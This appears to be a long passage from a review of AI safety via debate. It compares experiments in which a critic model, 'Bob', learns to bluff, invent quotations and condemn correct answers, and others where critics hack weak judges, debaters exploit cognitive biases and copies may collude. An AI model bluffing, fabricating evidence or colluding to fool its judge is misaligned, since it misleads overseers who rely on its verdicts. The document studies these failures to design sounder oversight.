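Bob's bluffing is partly a result of the design. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, both debaters could choose a true answer, but here Bob is rewarded more whenever the judge turns against Alice. If she is right on three problems out of four, he has no wrong answer to expose in three debates out of four, and can win votes only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They compare Bob to an attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they keep only Alice's first answer after training. But Alice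 and Bob share one set of weights, so the model that people use has also practiced bluffing. They list deception among the things that future work should measure.

With Alice's model frozen, they also tried rewarding Bob whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. He improved only slowly. He learned much faster to classify her solutions himself, so he could often tell what was true but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy. This reward was the closest in the experiment to a cooperative one for the critic, but it isn't a practical alternative because it requires knowing the true answers.

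A further test weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate lost some of its advantage, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique restored most of it, and her accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with accusations and words in capital letters, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without her reply.

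### The same contest with easier problems

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found more hacking. Their solver's accuracy also rose, and with a weak judge it rose more under debate than without a critic. But their critics learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver and then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

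Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues used an easier set that their model could already mostly solve, and they limited how much it could write so that it had something left to learn. A critic has few real errors to find when the solver is nearly always right. The critics in that experiment could also write several hundred words, while Bob could write at most 150. Bob took over the debate when he had no limit, so the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest.

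The solver kept improving while the judge got worse. This can happen because training of this kind typically compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these figures to 30 and 10 per cent. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it is still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. A critic that attacks every solution equally therefore does less damage to the solver's training than a solver that can make wrong answers look right. The danger is that the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers will disappear.

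Such problems have also occurred in prover-estimator debate, despite its theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on this protocol, and the models settled into either exploiting the estimator or exchanging nothing informative.

### When a critic helps the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested critics without training them. The critic could agree or disagree with a solution, and a weaker model from the same family judged. On programming and logic puzzles, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

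Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. They failed when either condition was missing. In the successful pairs, at least 91 per cent of the correct verdicts after a full debate rested on the judge's own checking. In one of the failures, a pair of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, that share fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one, as the judge began to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them.

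*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update, added mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right solutions and for recognising wrong ones.

| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
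| Logic: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

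Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare full debate with a solution and its author's defence. For training, the more relevant comparison is with the solution alone, which is what the judge saw in the Google DeepMind baseline. That comparison leaves four successes, because the mathematics result with the gpt-oss judge no longer counts. That judge did worse after seeing the author's defence, and debate only restored its performance to the level it reached with the solution alone.

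The table also shows that rebuttals added little. A single critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate, and sometimes more. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In training, accepting wrong solutions is more harmful than rejecting correct ones because it rewards bad answers.

The judges also tended to repeat their critics' mistakes. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, though the critic may have been wrong mainly on harder problems. They suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. This works well while the critic is trying to be accurate, but a critic like Bob, who learns to object to everything, would make the same judge useless.

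### Whether the critic has to be trained

Several of the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study helped even though they had nothing to win. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, examined whether pushing critics harder to win adds any benefit. They used best-of-n selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute: a model writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for answers the judge favors.

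For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 texts. They could then select solutions and critiques separately to imitate a solver and a critic with different amounts of training.

On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge preferred made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic stopped this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made almost no further difference to the solver's accuracy.

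Suppose the judge gives a wrong but impressive solution a 90 per cent chance of being right, and a correct but plain one 80 per cent. The wrong solution scores higher, so it is selected. A typical critique lowers the scores to 50 and 70 per cent, and the correct solution is selected instead. The most damaging critiques lower them to 30 and 60 per cent, but the choice is the same. A stronger critic helps the solver only where an ordinary critic leaves the wrong solution with the higher score.

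Kenton and colleagues drew a different conclusion from some preliminary runs. Critics that did not learn alongside Alice produced results similar to the baseline or worse, so they consider it essential to train Bob. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-n selection works on one question at a time and can't produce a habit such as impersonating the judge on every problem. Over a long training run, Alice can learn habits that get past a fixed critic, but a critic that is still learning can adapt to them. Gould and colleagues expect that the benefits of a stronger critic might appear under greater pressure. Their main analysis covered only 28 questions, with debaters that had no private reasoning, and they do not regard their result as conclusive.

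### People and weaker models as judges

Judges in training are usually AI models because people can't read millions of debates. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge, using debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned statements about little-known technologies. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges improved, as an earlier section described, but the results for AI judges were mixed:

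| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People gained the most, but they also had the most to learn, and they ended well below most of the AI judges in the table. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so Carro and colleagues also gave the models a general belief about each topic, false in half the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50 to 60 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not improve. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent.

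The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, and that developers can't assume it does the same for a model used in place of human judges. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training, because nobody had trained the debaters to exploit either kind of judge.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what might happen if debaters learned to exploit people. They created debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a framing that fixed attention on an early claim. Among 369 people, who earned a bonus for identifying the culprit, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the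 side whose speeches had been rewritten. The study had too few participants to establish the effect of any one technique.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. This selection makes the effect larger than an average piece of jargon would have, but it resembles training, which also keeps whatever works on a judge. But only one side in each debate used the technique, and the other side could not point it out. If both debaters were trained, both would learn such techniques, and the effects might partly cancel out. They did not cancel out between Alice and Bob until the researchers limited Bob's critiques.

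### What opposed rewards have achieved so far

Kenton and colleagues have shown that a weak judge can stay informative for much longer when the solver trains against a rival than when it trains without one, and that the solver gives better answers as a result. Their experiment produced an accurate solver and a critic that bluffs, whereas Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would be honest in every equilibrium.

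It also doesn't show that the rewards had to be opposed, because adding Bob introduced both a second opinion and a conflict of interest. A direct test, which none of these experiments included, would train a third pair of debaters who share a reward based on the verdict. They might collude, as Irving and colleagues feared, with Bob endorsing Alice's impersonations of the judge. The preliminary runs with a fixed critic are some evidence that the critic must keep learning, and a competitive reward is the only one tried so far that lets it keep learning without true answers.

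Mathematics also favours debate, because a judge can often check a disputed step. A judge may find it much harder to tell Bob's quibbles from real objections when the question is whether a research plan is promising or an essay is fair. Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether the benefits extend to such tasks. They had the true answers to their competition problems, so they could tell that their word limit worked. A developer without an answer key would also need some way to notice that the critic had started to win by other means.

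## Combining competitive rewards with cooperative moves

Kenton and colleagues told their critic to be an honest broker, but it learned from its competitive reward to attack nearly every solution. A designer who wants debaters to cooperate therefore has to change the rules or the rewards as well as the instructions. The designer can change who defends which answer, what moves the debaters may make, what record the judge sees, whether a debater can concede, when the debate ends, what verdicts the judge can give and how verdicts determine rewards.

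### Who defends which answer

In a pure contest, the designer assigns each debater a side. Both answers then get an advocate, even if the debaters privately agree, but at least one advocate often has to argue for something false. In a cooperative dialogue, the parties would defend what they believe. An audience member recommended this to Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, after his talk on AI debate. The audience member said that in peer review, authors make claims they believe, and reviewers look for flaws without having to defend the opposite.

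Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, replied that this works because people who ask to argue for something usually believe it. He did not want to assume that the side a model picks is the one the evidence supports best. He thought AI debate was more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He did expect debaters to get more freedom on open-ended questions.

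An experiment on moral dilemmas and contested opinions supports his caution. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views and kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive. The models tended to pick the judge's side. But the judge who actually decided the debates was not given such a character, and found the models more persuasive when they defended their own views. A model's choice of side may therefore reveal more about what it expects the judge to like than about what it believes.

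Another option is to let only the answerer choose. Kenton and colleagues did this and rewarded the critic for opposing whatever the answerer said. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, but not switch sides during the debate. A critic that is free to agree will leave some wrong answers unchallenged. The untrained critics in that study accepted wrong answers more often than they invented faults, especially on logic puzzles.

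### Permitted moves and the record

Designers can let debaters argue however they like and rely on the judge to punish bad arguments. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), Bowman and Tamera Lanham planned to do this at Anthropic. The debaters would learn what convinces the judge, while the judge would learn which habits of argument lead to accurate verdicts.

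However, unstructured debates between people had gone badly in 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to gain control of the discussion. The judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. A debater who chose how to break down a problem also had an advantage, because each step could be true while the overall approach was misleading.

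They therefore made the debaters respond to each other. In each round, each debater presents an argument of two to four claims, then objects to parts of the other's. The debater who receives an objection must concede or challenge it. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, while a challenged one may become the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. This requires a cooperative move, replying to objections, although the debaters still want opposite verdicts.

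Some cooperative moves don't depend on goodwill. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted from stories that the judge could not read. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still quote selectively but could not gain by inventing a passage.

Extra rules can also do harm. Kenton and colleagues had a solver with no critic write its solutions in short numbered steps, hoping these would be easier to check. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the model used capacity for formatting that it would otherwise have used for mathematics.

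The record of commitments also works differently in the two models. In a contest, debaters use it to catch each other in contradictions. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules for cross-examination, a debater may ask an earlier version of the opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. This discourages vague claims, but it also lets a debater exploit one careless answer out of ten. If every retraction lost the debate, debaters would have reason to make few checkable claims and to defend mistakes they had noticed.

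In a cooperative dialogue, the parties can correct earlier statements without losing anything, but if both accept a mistake, neither has a reason to look at it again. A designer can combine cooperative corrections with competitive rewards by keeping each original statement next to its correction and telling the judge to penalise contradictions that a debater refuses to acknowledge. The rule that adds conceded objections to an argument already allows this kind of correction.

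### Paying a critic to concede

Suppose that Alice answers a question and Bob can either attack her answer or concede that it is correct. If he attacks, he wins 20 per cent of the time when the answer is correct and 80 per cent of the time when it is flawed. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. If he thinks the answer has probability p of being correct, an attack is worth

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

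If conceding earns no reward, Bob should always attack, because attacking even an answer he knows to be correct gives him a 20 per cent chance of winning. If conceding earns a reward of 0.3, he does better to concede when his expected reward from attacking, 0.8 − 0.6p, is less than 0.3, where p is the probability he assigns to the answer being correct. He should therefore concede when p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

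The right payment for conceding depends on how often attacks succeed. Bob would never concede for less than 0.2, and for more than 0.8 he would concede even when he knew the answer was flawed. If he learned to bluff so well that 40 per cent of his attacks on correct answers succeeded, an attack would always be worth at least 0.4, and he would stop conceding for 0.3. The designer would therefore have to adjust the payment during training and would need some questions with known answers to measure how often attacks succeed.

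The designer also has to decide what Alice gets when Bob concedes. If she gets 1, the total is 1.3 instead of the usual 1. Keeping the total at 1 means giving her 0.7. But suppose Bob is rightly 90 per cent sure that her answer is correct. If he attacks, he can expect 0.26 and she can expect 0.74, so she gets 0.04 less when he concedes. When the total is fixed, the answerer loses whatever the critic gains by conceding. Alice might therefore prefer correct answers that look doubtful enough for Bob to attack. This side effect seems tolerable, since a conceded answer still earns her much more than the 0.2 she would expect from a flawed answer that Bob attacks.

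If the total rises to 1.3, the pair gains 0.3 by agreeing on any answer, including a flawed one. This creates a risk of collusion, but the risk might not matter in a single debate between two separate systems. If Bob knows that the answer is flawed, he expects 0.8 from attacking and only 0.3 from conceding, and he doesn't benefit from Alice's gain.

When debates are repeated, however, both debaters may do better by approving each other's flawed answers, as long as they don't know which debate will be the last. Suppose that Alice and Bob swap roles after every debate and that all their answers are flawed. If the critic always concedes, each debater averages 0.65 per debate. If the critic always attacks, each averages 0.5. A critic who attacks instead of conceding gains 0.5 in that debate but loses 0.8 in the next if the other retaliates.

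Using one model for both roles can also make collusion more likely. This doesn't by itself create a joint incentive if training credits each role only with its own reward, because a concession then still earns Bob 0.3. But a joint incentive does arise if the designer adds the two rewards together, or if the model comes to value the reward its other copy receives. Two copies may also coordinate easily because each can predict what the other will do.

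Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that simple debate assumes both debaters will faithfully act as adversaries. Fixing the total reward supports that assumption because the debaters can't increase their combined reward by cooperating, though they may still have other reasons to cooperate.

Researchers have hardly tested rewards for concessions in training. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Kenton and colleagues got no better results in preliminary runs that permitted draws than they did without a critic.

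### Stopping when the debaters agree

A contest usually runs for a fixed number of turns and ends with a winner. In a cooperative dialogue, the parties have no reason to continue once they agree. Skipping or stopping the debate at that point saves the judge's time, but the judge then has to decide how much weight to give the agreement.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested a protocol of this kind on difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models initially disagreed and exactly one was right. In each turn, the models identified the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then gave the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change sides.

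| Method | Accuracy with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate on average. But since one of the two advisers was always right, choosing between them by coin toss would have given 50 per cent accuracy, about the same as debate. Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have given 64.6 per cent, slightly more than disagreement resolution.

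The judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and in one count the judge accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both advisers settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o switched especially often, adopting the other model's answer in 86 per cent of its turns, often when its own answer had been right.

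A judge who accepts nearly every agreement can be useful if the advisers are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. They did not train the advisers, and a shared reward based on the verdict would have encouraged the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. For the first pair of advisers, it was 6.3 percentage points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups.

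The experiment left out questions on which the advisers agreed from the start, so it could not measure the mistakes they shared. If debate is skipped whenever the advisers agree, it will never catch these mistakes, and two copies of one model are likely to share many of them. A designer could reduce this risk by assigning an opponent to argue against a random sample of the agreed answers.

Even an assigned opponent may not know what is wrong with an argument. Another questioner asked Bowman what would happen if both debaters were confidently mistaken because they lacked the right theory. He answered that the judge would have to check all the evidence and logic instead of relying on the opponent to raise every problem. He expected that a successful case would often be close to a proof, which would make reliable debates long and expensive.

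### Letting the judge withhold a verdict

Bowman proposed letting an AI debate end without a winner, as an inquiry can end without an answer. Under his proposal, the judge should stay at 50–50 unless a debater has given fully satisfactory reasons for their answer, even if that debater argues better and answers every objection. He was content for many debates to end this way as long as the verdicts judges did give were right.

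Suppose a judge decides 100 debates and gets 80 right. If the judge could withhold a verdict in the 40 least certain cases, they might get 57 of the other 60 right, which would raise the accuracy of their verdicts from 80 to 95 per cent. The judge would avoid 17 wrong verdicts but give up 23 right ones. This is worthwhile if the question is whether a drug is safe, but not if somebody has to choose between two roads and has no other information.

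The benefit depends on judges knowing when they are unsure. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment supports the proposal, since judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable. But in Michael and colleagues' study of debates between people, judges who had practised for months still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions, according to Bowman.

He sees this high standard of proof and the presence of an opponent as partly redundant safeguards, but wants both. If the judge relied only on checking one side's argument, people's reasoning would have to be almost infallible. The written plan that Radhakrishnan quotes gives another reason to allow undecided debates: nobody should have to base a verdict on an obfuscated argument that neither side can clear up.

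Withholding a verdict also makes sense when an argument is bad but its conclusion may be true. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A judge who found a flaw in her reasoning might still have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict, which is harder than finding the flaw.

It is hard to decide how to reward an undecided debate. In Bowman's scheme, a judge who is 75 per cent confident in one answer gives its debater a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one. A judge at 50–50 would presumably give both zero reward. A debater with a weak case would then gain by confusing the judge, as in Kovařík's example. But penalising both debaters for confusion would discourage objections that are hard to explain.

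A designer could instead count an undecided debate as a loss for the answerer. This is reasonable when acting on a wrong answer would be much worse than having no answer. But the critic could then win just by creating doubt, so the judge should leave a debate undecided only after identifying a specific point that the answerer failed to establish.

None of these rules covers everything the judge may take away from the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not control everything a transcript conveys.

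### Sharing one prize among several debaters

Rewarding debaters for concessions raises the total reward when they agree. Another way to reward agreement is to divide a fixed prize among all the debaters who gave the winning answer. Sornwanee (2026) analyses such a game in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* and finds that its result can depend on whether the number of debaters is odd or even.

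All the debaters know the correct answer, but the human judge does not. The debaters name their answers one after another, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer and there is no debate. Otherwise, each debater presents evidence for its own answer in every round, and the judge picks the answer with more support. A randomly chosen debater who gave that answer receives a prize of 1, so if two debaters gave it, each has an expected prize of one half.

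The outcome depends on two small quantities. λ (lambda) measures how much easier it is to support the truth. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the judge's score for the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true. ε (epsilon) measures how much the debaters care whether the judge is right. They slightly prefer the judge to be right if ε is positive, and wrong if it is negative.

| Conditions | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
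|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to support (λ > 0), debaters slightly hostile (ε < 0) | All give the true answer | All give the false answer |
| Truth slightly harder to support (λ < 0), debaters slightly friendly (ε > 0) | All give the false answer | All give the true answer |

The side with more debaters wins because it presents more evidence. If an even number of debaters splits equally, the answer that is easier to support wins. Suppose there are two hostile debaters and the truth is easier to support. If the first one lies, the second can tell the truth, win the debate and collect the whole prize. The first therefore tells the truth, and the second agrees because it would lose by arguing against the truth, so no debate takes place.

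With three debaters there is always a majority, so λ makes no difference. If the first two disagree, the third can get half the prize by joining either of them, and a hostile debater will join the one who lied. The second debater can foresee this, so if the first tells the truth, the second does better to lie and split the prize with the third than to agree and split it three ways. The first would then get nothing for telling the truth, so all three lie.

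Sornwanee makes strong assumptions. There are only two possible answers, and the debaters commit to theirs in sequence. They can always find more evidence for either answer, and the judge adds it up without considering that they selected it. Both λ and ε must be small, and there must be enough rounds to overcome the judge's initial opinion. For example, if the judge initially thinks the false answer is nine times as likely as the true one and λ is 0.1, two opposed debaters need 22 rounds. Finally, the debaters play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each would make its best choice in every situation that could arise and expects the others to do the same.

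The result is too fragile for a designer to use in choosing the number of debaters, because it depends on the signs of λ and ε, and λ probably varies from question to question. But it does show that adding a third debater to break ties can do harm. With two debaters, honesty depends on whether the truth is easier to support, which is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped. Adding a third makes honesty depend instead on the debaters' goodwill, which an overseer of untrusted systems cannot assume.

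### Choosing rewards and moves for a purpose

The best combination depends on what the dialogue is for. Someone auditing an answer from an untrusted system needs an opponent who gains by exposing the answer's flaws, and rules that make both sides answer objections. In that setting, it is acceptable if the dialogue occasionally ends without a verdict.

People who each know part of the answer have more reason to share a reward, provided that they can eventually check the result. A and B can run the sorting program, so they could both earn a bonus if it passes an independent test. They may still be reluctant to change their minds. In Handfield and colleagues' model, a true belief adds w to a person's payoff and each change of mind subtracts 1. Debaters with those preferences who could choose whether to switch a belief would do so only if the probability that the other side is right exceeded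 1/2 + 1/(2w), which is 70 per cent when w is 2.5. Paying them 1 for each change would lower the threshold to 50 per cent, but the payment should cover only one change per belief, because otherwise they could earn money by switching back and forth.

Questions about values have no answer key for checking a judge's verdict. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety argument for debate-trained systems, which covers only conceptual and empirical questions in AI research. Rewarding debaters for winning over the judge might teach them to side with the judge's existing opinions, as the models did when Carro and colleagues let them choose sides. Assigning sides would at least ensure that the judge hears the other view. Debaters should also speak at the same time, because Carro and colleagues found that judges favoured whoever spoke second.

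Bowman imagined a small group of highly trained judges using debate to verify safety, and did not expect it to become a product for ordinary users. Helping a user understand something is a different task. To learn, the user needs to be able to ask questions and hear what is uncertain. The natural reward for this task is how well the user later answers new questions alone, because a user can feel convinced without having understood anything.

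| Purpose | Suitable rewards | Suitable moves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing an untrusted answer | Opposed, with a fixed total | Assigned critic, compulsory replies to objections, cross-examination, withheld verdicts | The critic bluffs or creates confusion |
| Pooling partial knowledge | Shared, based on a later check of the result | Free choice of sides, volunteered facts, concessions, stopping on agreement with random checks | Everyone agrees on the same mistake |
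| Settling values | None for winning over the judge | Assigned sides, simultaneous speeches, no compulsory verdict | Debaters flatter the judge |
| Helping a user understand | Based on the user's later performance without help | Questions, explanations, the best case for each side, admissions of uncertainty | The user is persuaded but learns little |
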